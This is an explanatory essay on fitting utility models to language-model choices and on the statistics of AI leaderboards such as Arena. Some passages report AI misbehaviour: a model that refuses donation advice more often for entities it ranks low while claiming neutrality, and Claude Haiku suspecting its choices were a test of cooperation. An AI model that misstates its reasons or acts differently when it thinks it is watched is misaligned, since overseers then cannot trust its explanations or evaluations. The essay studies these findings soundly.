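Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) requires the odds between two options to stay the same whatever else is on the menu. Pairwise data can't test this, because each pair appears on only one menu. Suppose an auditor asks a language model to choose which project to fund from a school, mosquito nets and a malaria vaccine, two at a time, and each project wins half of its contests. A Bradley-Terry model fits these data perfectly and predicts that each project will get a third of the choices from the full list. But if the language model treats nets and vaccines as two ways of fighting malaria, the school will get half.

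The same caution applies to scores from long menus, because the logit that Allouah and colleagues fitted to pages of eight products also assumes IIA. If a shop withdrew one toothpaste, the model would predict that its sales would pass to the other seven in proportion to their existing shares, even if one of the seven was nearly identical to the withdrawn product.

An auditor who wants to predict choices from a longer menu should therefore include some menus of that length in the audit. Adding a near-copy of one option tests for substitution, and adding an option that is plainly worse than one rival but not the other tests for attraction. The auditor should rotate the positions on each menu and ask everything twice, so that noise isn't mistaken for a shift. Testing regularity takes more answers than detecting a change in the top choice. If adding an option raises another option's share from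 50 to 55 per cent, the auditor needs about 800 independent answers to each menu for the rise to reach twice its standard error.

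## From fitted utilities to claims about values and behaviour

Suppose an auditor has balanced the order of the options, varied the wording and found that one set of utilities predicts a language model's choices well. Many audits then go on to say what the model values and what it is likely to do. The argument has four steps:

1. A utility model fits the choices.
2. The fitted utilities stay much the same when the questions change.
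3. The utilities therefore reflect what the system values.
4. The system will therefore act on them.

Mazeika and colleagues take all four steps and write that utilities give language models "an evaluative framework, or value system, to guide their actions". Autenrieth interprets fit more cautiously, as a sign that the preferences are coherent.

Utilities can predict behaviour without reflecting values. A model might recommend certain charities only because its training text contained more praise for them. It might also have values that its training stops it from acting on, so values and behaviour need separate tests.

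### Preference or belief

A good fit doesn't show that the answers express preferences, because random utility models also fit answers to factual questions. By Chawla and colleagues' component counts, three of seven language models had a single ordering, or very nearly one, for city populations, but only one did for the Moral Machine's dilemmas about whose lives to save. The fit of a single ordering therefore doesn't measure how firmly a language model holds a value.

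The two cases differ in the question asked. An auditor who asks which outcome a model would "prefer" assumes that the answer reflects the model's own preferences. The model might instead be predicting what most people would prefer, working out what a good assistant should say, or picking the better piece of news, as in the dispute over exchange rates.

*Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) compared two of these readings. It used a standard task that measures how much weight people give to someone else's payoff, with nine possible answers to each item. Some prompts asked the language model to choose as a participant, and others asked it to predict what a participant would prefer. On average, the predictions were more generous than the choices, which is some evidence against the idea that the models simply report what people would say. However,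 a model that chooses "as a participant" may still be playing a role.

Beliefs also affect choices through their expected consequences. Suppose a model advises whether to treat a patient who may have an infection. Let p be the probability of infection, M the harm of leaving an infection untreated and F the harm of treating a healthy patient. Treatment is the better choice when

pM > (1 − p)F

If the model is evenly split between treating and waiting, M/F equals (1 − p)/p, where p is the probability it assigns to infection, M is the harm it assigns to a missed infection, and F is the harm it assigns to needless treatment. With p at 0.2, it behaves as if a missed infection were four times as bad as needless treatment, and with p at 0.5, as if the two were equally bad. An auditor who sees only the advice can't tell whether the model gives missed infections a lot of weight or assigns infection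 a high probability.

In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues ask the model for its probabilities as well as its decision, then fit a discrete choice model to recover the costs that best explain the decisions. This separates belief from preference, provided that the model's decisions depend on the probabilities it reports.

Mazeika and colleagues also have evidence beyond fit. They compared a model's utility for a lottery, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, with the average utility of its possible outcomes. The two were closer in more capable models, including when the model had to estimate the probabilities itself, such as the chance of a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028.

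In another test, the researchers wrote 20 scenarios in which two starting situations led to a good or a bad ending with different probabilities. In larger models, the utilities of the starting situations agreed better with the endings they were likely to lead to. The agreement was much worse when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic, for example by having hard work make a promotion less likely.

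These results would be surprising if the utilities were arbitrary labels. They suggest that larger models judge how good an outcome is and take its likely consequences into account. But a model could judge outcomes without wanting any of them, just as a dog show judge can rank dogs consistently without wanting to own one.

### Stated and revealed choices

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which researchers infer from what people choose. The distinction is hard to apply to language models. Mazeika and colleagues describe their forced choices mainly as stated preferences, while Chawla and colleagues call the same kind of data revealed preferences. Both descriptions are reasonable, because a model's answer of "A" is both a report and a choice, though the choice has no consequences.

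Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, compared models' answers to general questions with their choices in concrete situations. They wrote 23 general questions, each with ten paraphrases and several scenarios. They measured how much the rate of following a principle shifted between the questions and the scenarios, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average shift was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. They left Claude 3.7 Sonnet out of the comparison because it gave neutral answers to about 84 per cent of the general questions, although it did choose a side in the concrete scenarios.

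Some of these shifts aren't contradictions. GPT-4.1 agreed that it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and it chose to swerve a car to kill one pedestrian instead of five. When swerving would kill two people, it stayed on course. Gu and colleagues count this as a departure from utilitarianism, but the model had agreed only to trading one life for five.

Another general question about people was whether they put looks above money when choosing a partner. The scenarios then told GPT-4.1 that it was Peter or Kate. As Peter it chose the better-looking partner, and as Kate the richer one. Someone who believes that men and women differ on average could give all three answers. Nottingham, in *lit review stated vs revealed preferences*, objects to telling a model that it is Peter, and to treating its choice of "she" or "he" for a nurse or an engineer as gender bias.

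Chance also adds to the measured shift. If a model were evenly split on both kinds of question and researchers estimated each rate from ten answers, the two estimates would differ by about 0.18 on average. The figures of 0.371 and 0.355 therefore probably overstate the inconsistency.

In the Kate example, GPT-4.1 explained its choice by saying that Kate would want compatibility and long-term stability. It didn't mention gender, although the two prompts differed only in the people's names and genders. An auditor who had only asked for reasons would have missed what changed the answer.

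Both halves of this study use forced-choice questions, so it compares a model's abstract answers with its concrete ones rather than its answers with its actions. Fitted utilities can also shift when a model reasons before answering, as they did for risk aversion and for exchange rates between lives.

### Do models work harder for outcomes they prefer?

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Yujun Zhou and Christopher Ackerman tested whether fitted utilities motivate a model. They used seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, and four sets of outcomes. Three sets involved saving some number of people of a given religion, people of a given nationality, or animals of a given species. The fourth contained political policies. The 28 fitted Thurstone rankings predicted between 88.9 and 100 per cent of held-out choices, averaging 94.4 per cent. They also almost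 always placed saving more members of a group above saving fewer, as a sensible ranking should.

Each model then wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts and technical incident reports, and translated passages from Chinese. The prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's piece won. One version offered an outcome from the top third of the model's ranking, and the other offered one from the bottom third. Three language models that couldn't see the promised outcome compared the two pieces in both orders and decided by majority.

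This produced 8,400 pairs, of which 3,865 had a winner and the rest were ties. The piece written for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the decided pairs, with a 95 per cent interval of 48.7 to 53.6. The rate ranged from 47.9 per cent for translations to 53.8 for grant abstracts.

None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage. This is weak evidence by itself, because an average combination had only about 138 decided pairs, and after the correction for 28 tests a model would have needed to win about 64 per cent of them to show one. The pooled result is much more informative. Even at the top of its interval, with ties included, the preferred outcome would yield the better piece in only about three more pairs per hundred than the other outcome.

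Zhou and Ackerman also ran comparisons to check that the writing could change and that the judges would notice.

| First version of the prompt | Second version | Decided pairs won by the first |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome | Dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Preferred outcome | Care at a children's hospital | 48.6% |
| Plea for maximum effort | No plea | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class essayist" | "You are a skilled essayist" | 61.2% |
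| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

The plea for effort improved the writing in 25 of the 28 combinations, so the models weren't already writing as well as they could. Letting them reason before writing essays didn't make the preferred outcomes any more effective.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices between outcomes aren't evidence that the preferences have incentive value or affect behaviour elsewhere. They add that preferences which look misaligned are "not necessarily a safety concern", and suggest that the feelings that accompany such preferences in people may be absent too. They caution that they didn't test the newest frontier models and that goal-seeking could still appear in other settings.

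The experiment is strong evidence that these rewards don't noticeably improve these models' writing. It is weaker evidence about values in general, because developers train assistants to do good work whoever benefits. A nurse who treats pleasant and unpleasant patients equally well still has likes and dislikes. The plea for effort did improve the writing, but it is an instruction, and the models learned to follow instructions. The improvement shows that quality can change, but not that a model with preferences would change it for a reward.

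The models also wrote worse when the outcome was harmful, which complicates the conclusion. One harmful outcome was research into biological weapons aimed at ethnic groups, which the models would surely rank near the bottom. Safety training probably explains the drop in quality, but the models' effort did depend on the outcome.

The main data contain a hint of the same pattern. The preferred outcome won 57.3 per cent of the time in the tenth of pairs with the largest utility gaps. Ackerman attributes this to poor writing for the policies the models disliked most. A rate that far from 50 per cent would appear by chance in at least one of ten such groups about 4 per cent of the time, so the result needs a fresh test. Models may put less effort into outcomes they strongly reject, even if they put no extra effort into those they favour.

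A reader of the study suggested that the models could tell the competition was fake. Ackerman replied that the harmful outcomes appeared in the same kind of prompt and did affect the writing, and that the models' reasoning rarely showed any suspicion. The second point is better than the first, because safety training could make a model respond to the mention of a biological weapon whether or not it believed the story.

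### What an open question adds

Mazeika and colleagues reached a very different conclusion by asking open questions. They asked, for example, which painting in the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum a model would save from a fire if it could save only one. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility over 60 per cent of the time, and the researchers took this as a sign that models increasingly use their utilities to make decisions.

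If there were ten paintings to choose from, guessing would give 10 per cent, so a result of 60 per cent is good evidence that the utilities aren't just a by-product of the letters A and B. It's harder to say whether 60 per cent is high or low for a model that follows its utilities. In a logit with five options, an option with a utility 2 units above four equal rivals is chosen 65 per cent of the time. A noisy chooser that followed its utilities perfectly could therefore score about 60 per cent.

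The test also measures only hypothetical choices, which have no consequences. Fame could explain the agreement between formats, because a model trained on more text about one painting than the others may name that painting under either format.

Changing the utilities and then observing the behaviour would be more convincing. Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to match the answers of a simulated citizens' assembly. This raised its agreement with the assembly's majority from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. Its score on the open questions fell only from 36.6 to 30.0 per cent, and they infer that it still used its utilities. A sharper test would use only questions on which the old and new utilities disagree, and check which set the free-text answers match.

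The open questions and the writing competition test different things, so both results can be right. The open questions show that a preference persists when the model answers in its own words, while the competition shows that the preference doesn't affect unrelated work.

### Advice, refusals and games

Slama, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute looked at behaviour between these two extremes in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026). They had five unnamed frontier models compare 72 entities that a user might donate to. They also asked the models to rank 36 of these directly, and these rankings had correlations of 0.91 to 0.92 with those from the comparisons. In separate conversations, they then asked the models for advice or gave them work to do.

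| Behaviour | Relation to the model's own ranking |
|---|---|
| Advising which of two entities to donate to | Correlation of 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Dividing $100,000 among 36 entities | Correlation of 0.80 to 0.91 |
| Refusing to give donation advice | More refusals for lower-ranked entities (correlation of 0.57 to 0.83) |
| Answering reading questions to win a donation | Slightly more accurate for preferred entities in two models, less accurate in one, no clear relation in two |
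| Completing longer agentic tasks | No effect found |

The high correlations for advice aren't surprising, because "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should I donate to?" are similar questions. A belief that one entity does better work would explain both answers. The reason hardly matters to users, though, because those who ask for advice will hear more often about whichever charity the model ranks higher.

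The results for reading and agentic tasks agree with those of Zhou and Ackerman. In both studies, preferences had little or no consistent effect on how well the models worked.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated how much models care about a partner's payoff, the environment and inequality, first from questionnaires and then from strategic games. The questionnaires implied more concern for the partner and the environment than the games did. Concern about inequality was close to zero in both. An auditor who relied on the questionnaires would therefore have expected more generous play. However, a player who expects to be exploited may cooperate less without caring less about the partner, so beliefs about the partner could account for part of the gap.

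*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* gives a reason to expect such uneven results. Even in people, broad personality traits predict specific behaviour weakly, while an intention to do a particular thing predicts it much better. By the same logic, a model's ranking of charities should predict its advice about charities, but there is little reason to expect its ranking of nationalities to predict the quality of an essay it writes.

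### Task preferences in system cards

Developers have used pairwise choices to study their own models. As part of its work on model welfare, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 pairs of tasks, asked which it would rather do, and converted the answers into Elo scores, which come from a version of the Bradley-Terry model used to rate chess players. Anthropic included the test in its 2025 system card for Claude 4, a report on the model's abilities and risks.

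Opus 4's strongest preference was against harmful tasks, such as engineering a deadly virus. It showed a weaker preference for being free to write whatever it liked, and a weak one for easy tasks over hard ones. Its choices had no measurable relation to the subject of a task or to its type, such as coding or recalling facts.

An independent researcher later gave GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 the five tasks that Opus 4 had liked most and the five it had liked least, along with "Do nothing" and "Do anything you like". Both this researcher and Anthropic set the score for opting out at zero, so a positive score implies that the model would usually rather do the task than nothing.

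The signs were the same for both models and didn't change when the models answered in free text instead of a fixed format. The sizes changed considerably, partly because free text let the models refuse to choose between two harmful tasks, which left fewer answers to estimate those scores from.

The researcher also offered two tasks in a row as a single option. The score for a sequence roughly followed the sum of the two tasks' scores. However, Haiku preferred many single tasks to doing nothing, yet preferred doing nothing to sequences of those same tasks. Fixed scores that add up can't produce that pattern, although a person might similarly enjoy washing one car but prefer doing nothing to washing two.

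These measures are more useful for assessing alignment than welfare. Developers train their models to avoid harmful tasks, so a strongly negative score for such tasks is a sign that the training worked. Concluding that a task is bad for the model also requires a reason to think that its choices track its wellbeing, however well the utility model fits those choices. In the independent test, the models picked tasks but never had to do them. Haiku sometimes replied that the harmful options were there to test whether it would cooperate, so some of its answers may reflect how it behaves in tests.

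### Is it all just a questionnaire?

The best case for utility models is that they compress a great deal of data, which is true whether or not language models want anything. In the experiment by Zhou and Ackerman, 150 outcomes about people of different nationalities formed 11,175 possible pairs, and one fitted mean per outcome was enough to predict 93.4 per cent of held-out choices on average. Utility models can also predict answers to related questions, as the donation advice shows.

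Fitted utilities can also reveal biases that a model may deny, such as GPT-4o's unequal exchange rates between lives. A clearer example is one of the models that Slama and colleagues tested, which would have looked even-handed from its explanations alone. It gave neutrality as its reason in 87 to 94 per cent of its refusals, whether it ranked the entity high or low, but it refused more often when it ranked the entity low.

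The most serious objection is that the utilities describe only answers to a questionnaire. The questions are artificial, the answers are often a single letter, and they have no consequences for the model. On this view, an auditor who calls the utilities a value system has mistaken a pattern in the answers for a cause of behaviour.

Utilities fitted to a chatbot's answers can still be useful for predicting similar answers, since answering questions is a large part of what a chatbot does. Voters' answers to pollsters are useful in a similar way, because they predict votes. But this doesn't justify the further claim that the model has goals it would pursue in other work, and the writing competition is direct evidence against one version of that claim.

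Despite this objection, the biases can still do harm. When people ask a model for advice, it can steer their donations towards the charities it ranks highly, even if it wouldn't write a better essay for any of those charities.

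## Leaderboards, where AI systems are the options

On a public leaderboard, people choose between AI systems. The best-known leaderboard opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and is now called Arena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous systems side by side, and votes for one of them or for a tie. The site reveals which systems wrote the answers only after the vote. Arena counts a tie as half a win for each system, fits a Bradley-Terry model to the votes, and ranks the systems by the resulting scores.

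Arena publishes the scores on the scale of chess ratings, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one:

P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−lead/400))

| Lead in points | Expected win rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 51.4% |
| 50 | 57.1% |
| 100 | 64.0% |
| 200 | 76.0% |
| 400 | 90.9% |

A lead of 174 points equals a utility gap of 1 in the logit model of the earlier sections. Small leads take many votes to establish. When two systems are 100 points apart, about 50 decisive votes between them put the leader's expected win rate two standard errors above one half, while a 10-point lead requires about 4,800 votes to reach the same threshold.

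The conversion from points to win rates is easy to get wrong. On 4 May 2026, about 50 points separated the first and fiftieth systems on Arena. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) puts the leader's chance of beating the fiftieth at 53 per cent, but the correct figure is 57 per cent. The error comes from using e in the formula instead of 10. Other leaderboards do use e. *DashArena* (Wang and Deng, 2026), which ranks systems that build data dashboards, has the same starting score of 1,000 and multiplier of 400 as Arena, but a lead of 100 points there means a win rate of 56 per cent, compared with 64 per cent on Arena.

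### What varies from vote to vote

Each time Arena compares the same two systems, the user, the prompt and the sampled answers are usually all new, and the score averages over all three. A win rate of 64 per cent could mean that 64 per cent of users always prefer one system, that it is better on 64 per cent of prompts, or that its answers vary and beat the other system's 64 per cent of the time. The public votes that Moondra and colleagues analysed don't identify the voters, so nobody can use them to separate disagreement between users from inconsistency within one user.

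A single Bradley-Terry score also doesn't show how much a system's answers vary in quality. Suppose every rival's answers have a mean quality of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A steady system has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and an erratic system has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. Under Thurstone's formula, both systems beat the rivals 67 per cent of the time, so both would get the same score from those contests, about 125 points above the rivals.

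Users would notice the difference, because the erratic system gives an answer of quality below −1 about one time in six, and the steady system about one time in 740. The erratic system would win 60 per cent of their direct contests, although equal Bradley-Terry scores predict an even split. Someone who needs a reliable assistant would still be better off with the steady system.

### One score for every language and every voter

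Moondra and colleagues compared groups of voters using about 89,000 decisive Arena votes on 52 systems, with prompts in 116 languages. They fitted a separate ranking to each language, language family and type of task. The top five systems overall moved by an average of 5 to 14 places in the language-family rankings. Grok 4, one of those five, came last for the Afro-Asiatic family, which includes Arabic and Hebrew.

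This is good reason to check the ranking for one's own language, but some of the study's other figures are weaker evidence than they seem. Moondra and colleagues report that most votes are cancelled by an opposite vote on the same pair, giving the share as nearly two-thirds in one place and 72 per cent in another. But 72 per cent of votes would cancel if every pair split 64 to 36 purely by chance, and one score per system could produce such splits.

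Gaps between scores were far larger within individual languages than overall. Small samples may explain part of this difference, because some languages have as few as 50 votes and Bradley-Terry scores grow without limit when one side always wins. Random groups of votes showed smaller gaps, which suggests that the language effect is partly real, provided that the random groups were as small as the language groups.

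Their best-known result is that five rankings together cover 96 per cent of votes, while the overall ranking covers 21 per cent. A set of rankings covers a vote if at least one of them gives the actual winner a high enough probability. This test is easy to pass, because two rankings that confidently predict opposite results would together cover every vote, even if the voters had chosen by tossing coins.

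*HUMAINE*, a leaderboard from Prolific, a company that recruits paid research participants, found smaller differences. More than 20,000 people in the United States and Britain compared 27 systems. Prolific recruited them from 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity and politics, then weighted the results to match the census. The leaderboard's model gives each system a baseline score plus an adjustment for each group the participant belongs to, and uses Davidson's method for ties. When the data show little variation between, say, age groups, the model shrinks all the age adjustments towards zero.

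Age divided the voters most and politics least, but none of these differences changed the top ranks much. Gemini 2.5 Pro had about a 97 per cent probability of ranking first for overall preference. Ties were most common on trust, ethics and safety, perhaps because many conversations didn't raise these issues. These results are compatible with large differences between languages, because a system may write worse in Arabic than in English, whereas people of different ages in Britain mostly judge it in the same language.

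### Scores that depend on the prompt

Arena can also let a system's score vary with the prompt. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai, 2026) writes each score as a constant plus a weighted sum of the prompt's features, such as its length. It calculates confidence intervals for the difference in score between each pair of systems on a given kind of prompt. If one of a system's four rivals is clearly better, two are clearly worse and the fourth could be either, the system ranks second or third.

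The method was illustrated with five older systems and about 55,000 Arena votes. The estimated order changed as prompts became longer, but the ranges of possible ranks also widened. For long enough prompts, several of the systems could no longer be ranked against each other. A separate leaderboard for long prompts would therefore have shown an exact order that the votes didn't support.

In *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (2025), the economist El Hadi Caoui fitted a mixed logit to Arena votes from 2024 and 2025 to model why people vote as they do. In the model, the utility of an answer depends on features such as its tone, length and formatting, as well as its system's benchmark results. The weights on these features vary between users, and the average weights vary with the content of the prompt.

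Preferences differed mainly over style. Complex language made an answer more attractive in mathematics and coding but less attractive in most requests for practical advice. Bold text, tables and lists helped most when people wanted information or advice. Systems with high scores on coding benchmarks did better on technical prompts and worse on writing and casual conversation. A single Arena score combines these preferences in proportions that depend on what visitors ask.

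Because the model assigns a value to each feature, Caoui could also estimate how much better off users became as the available systems changed. Between July 2024 and July 2025, the benefit per user rose by 38 per cent assuming people pick the best system for each prompt, and by 54 per cent assuming they stay with one company. For the average user, 61 per cent of the gain came from more capable systems and the rest from answers that better suited people's tastes. Caoui puts the gain at $37 to $53 a month. Arena votes involve no prices, so the dollar figures rely on a separate survey, in which Americans valued their use of language models at $98 a month.

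### The objection from social choice

Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues argue in *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) that a leaderboard should represent minorities as well as the average voter. They imagine six systems, a to f, and two populations of users. In the divided population, 60 per cent rank the systems from a to f and the other 40 per cent rank them from f to a. In the mixed population, the users have ten different rankings between them, but everyone's favourite is a, b or c.

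In both populations, the system with the earlier letter wins every pairwise contest by 60 to 40, so Bradley-Terry ranks the systems from a to f regardless of the number of votes. If users try the top three, everyone in the mixed population will find their favourite, but 40 per cent of the divided population will see only the three systems they like least. Pairwise data cannot distinguish the two populations, and the same limit makes a polarised language model look indifferent.

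Haghtalab and colleagues propose a rule called local stability. A list of the top k systems is locally stable if no more than 1/k of users prefer any one system outside the list to everything on it. The list a, b, c fails in the divided population because 40 per cent of users prefer f to all three, and the limit is 33 per cent. Putting f in the top three would fix this, even though f loses every contest on average.

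Their method for finding such lists asks each user for several comparisons, and the number grows with k, the length of the list. It guarantees only that the share of dissatisfied users stays below roughly 16/k. For a top ten, that limit is 160 per cent, so the guarantee is meaningless. The practical evidence for the method comes from their simulations, some of them based on Arena data. In these, the method did much better than its guarantee, while the Bradley-Terry ranking sometimes broke the rule.

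A developer choosing one default system for everyone may still prefer the Bradley-Terry order, since 60 per cent of the divided population would be happier with system a. The objection matters more when people use the leaderboard to draw up a shortlist.

### Two votes out of 57,477

Even if one score per system were appropriate, the votes might not reliably determine which system ranks first. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. On Chatbot Arena, removing two of the 57,477 votes put one version of GPT-4 ahead of another.

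The version in second place had lost both votes to much weaker systems, ranked 43rd and 45th. Such upsets influence the fit most, because each vote pulls on a score in proportion to the gap between the result and the predicted probability. If a system has a 90 per cent chance of winning, a loss pulls its score down nine times as hard as a win pulls it up.

| Data | Votes or games removed to change the leader | Share of the total |
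|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 17 of 109,892 | 0.016% |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, human judges | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench's rankings are more robust because experts judged answers to carefully designed questions. That may be right, but MT-bench also compares only six systems, and a leader with a wider margin is harder to overtake regardless of who the judges are. The basketball figure shows that first places can be fragile outside AI too.

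Two versions of GPT-4 were almost tied, and a deliberate search found the two votes that mattered most. Removing two votes at random would almost certainly have changed nothing, so the result doesn't mean that the whole ranking is arbitrary. But announcing a winner on such a small lead is unwise, and someone who wanted to rig the order would need very few votes. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) reports that reversing three votes or adding nine changed the leader in the same data.

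Oyarhoseini and colleagues had to remove five votes to change the ranking, where Huang and colleagues had removed two. Both methods use approximations to find influential votes, so removing fewer might be enough. Oyarhoseini and colleagues also tried a stricter standard, under which one system overtakes another only if their confidence intervals no longer overlap. This took about 13 times as many changes on average across their data sets. Reporting systems with overlapping intervals as tied therefore gives considerable but incomplete protection.

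### Private variants and unequal sampling

Developers can also influence a leaderboard through what they submit. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Arena let developers test several versions of a system privately and publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4 in 2025. Several of the study's researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

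Choosing the best of several noisy scores exaggerates a system's quality. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues submitted the same system twice under different names. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other systems in between. Arena replied, correctly, that the two confidence intervals overlap. Chance could easily produce a 17-point difference, but a developer who can publish the higher score still benefits from it.

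The two sides disagree most about the size of the benefit. In one passage, Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants, but in another they report about 50 points from 20. Arena objected that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. Arena estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and said that it disappears as new users vote on the published system.

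Arena is right about the effect of luck alone. The intervals in the experiment with identical systems imply a standard error of about 11 points, so the best of 27 identical entries would score about 21 points too high on average, and more votes would shrink that excess. Picking the best of ten variants would gain 100 points only if their scores had a standard deviation of about 65 points. That is much larger than the standard error, so most of the gain would come from real differences in how well the variants please Arena's voters.

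Arena considers it good when testing helps developers find their best model, but the variant its voters like most may not be the best for other purposes, or the one the public gets. Willison recounts that the version of Llama 4 that did so well on the leaderboard was not the one Meta released. Collecting new votes on the unreleased version would not have corrected this mismatch.

Arena also showed some systems far more often than others. On their busiest days, individual systems from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34 per cent of contests, while the peak for the start-up Reka was 3.3 per cent. Arena says it shows the best systems more often to improve users' experience. If the Bradley-Terry model is correct, uneven sampling mainly makes scores less precise for the rarely shown systems. But if the model is wrong, a system's score also depends on which opponents it met and what users were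 asking at the time.

For the same reason, removing old systems can distort the scores of those that remain. Singh and colleagues found that Arena had effectively stopped showing 205 of 243 systems without announcing it. Arena promised to mark retired systems clearly. It also said that if a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, it would label the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in.

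Developers whose systems appear often have a further advantage, because they can collect the prompts and train on them. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, raising the share of Arena data in a fixed training budget from zero to 70 per cent increased a system's win rate on a test called ArenaHard from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and a language model as judge, so the experiment doesn't measure the gain on the live leaderboard.

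### When the wrong model gives the right order

Wang and Deng tested whether the choice of statistical model affects their ranking of seven AI systems and a set of dashboards made by people. Bradley-Terry, Thurstone's model with equal variances and a simple average of win rates all gave the same order. This agreement offers limited reassurance, because nearly every system was compared with every other on all 120 tasks, and Bradley-Terry scores always reproduce each system's total wins. With such balanced comparisons, the order by score has to match the order by average win rate almost regardless of whether the model is correct. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) uses this link between Bradley-Terry scores and average win rates, or Borda counts, to explain why strategic voting works on Bradley-Terry leaderboards.

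Changing the mix of tasks had slightly more effect. When Wang and Deng gave every topic equal weight, two closely matched systems swapped places.

Arena's schedule is much less balanced, so a test on its votes is more informative. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, examined 1.8 million votes on 129 systems. They suspected that votes between close relatives would be more one-sided than the scores predict, because two similar answers differ in only a few details and voters can concentrate on those. They added a multiplier k to the Bradley-Terry formula:

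log-odds of i over j = k · (V(i) − V(j))

With k fixed at 1 for unrelated systems, the estimates were 1.37 for two versions of one system, 1.26 for two sizes of the same generation and 1.12 for other systems from one developer. For example, Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7 per cent of their decisive contests, while their results against shared opponents implied 60.3 per cent. In Thurstone's model, a positive correlation between the quality of the two answers would produce this pattern. It could also arise if users differ in which qualities they care about and related systems share those qualities. The votes can't separate the two explanations.

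The size of the effect for versions depends on how one treats ties. Related systems tie more often, and the multiplier falls from 1.37 to 1.21 when Davidson's model includes all the ties.

Correcting for these relationships barely changed the leaderboard. The old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.9999, systems moved by 2.2 points on average, and no two siblings swapped places. About 89 per cent of votes compare unrelated systems, so those votes largely determine the order. A multiplier also widens the gap between two siblings without reversing it.

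The same error matters to a developer who wants to know how often users will prefer a new version to the old one. In simulations by Bakshi and colleagues, about 260 direct votes between the two versions estimated the win rate to within three percentage points. When the votes compared each version with other systems, the estimate stayed about 2.5 points off no matter how many votes were added.
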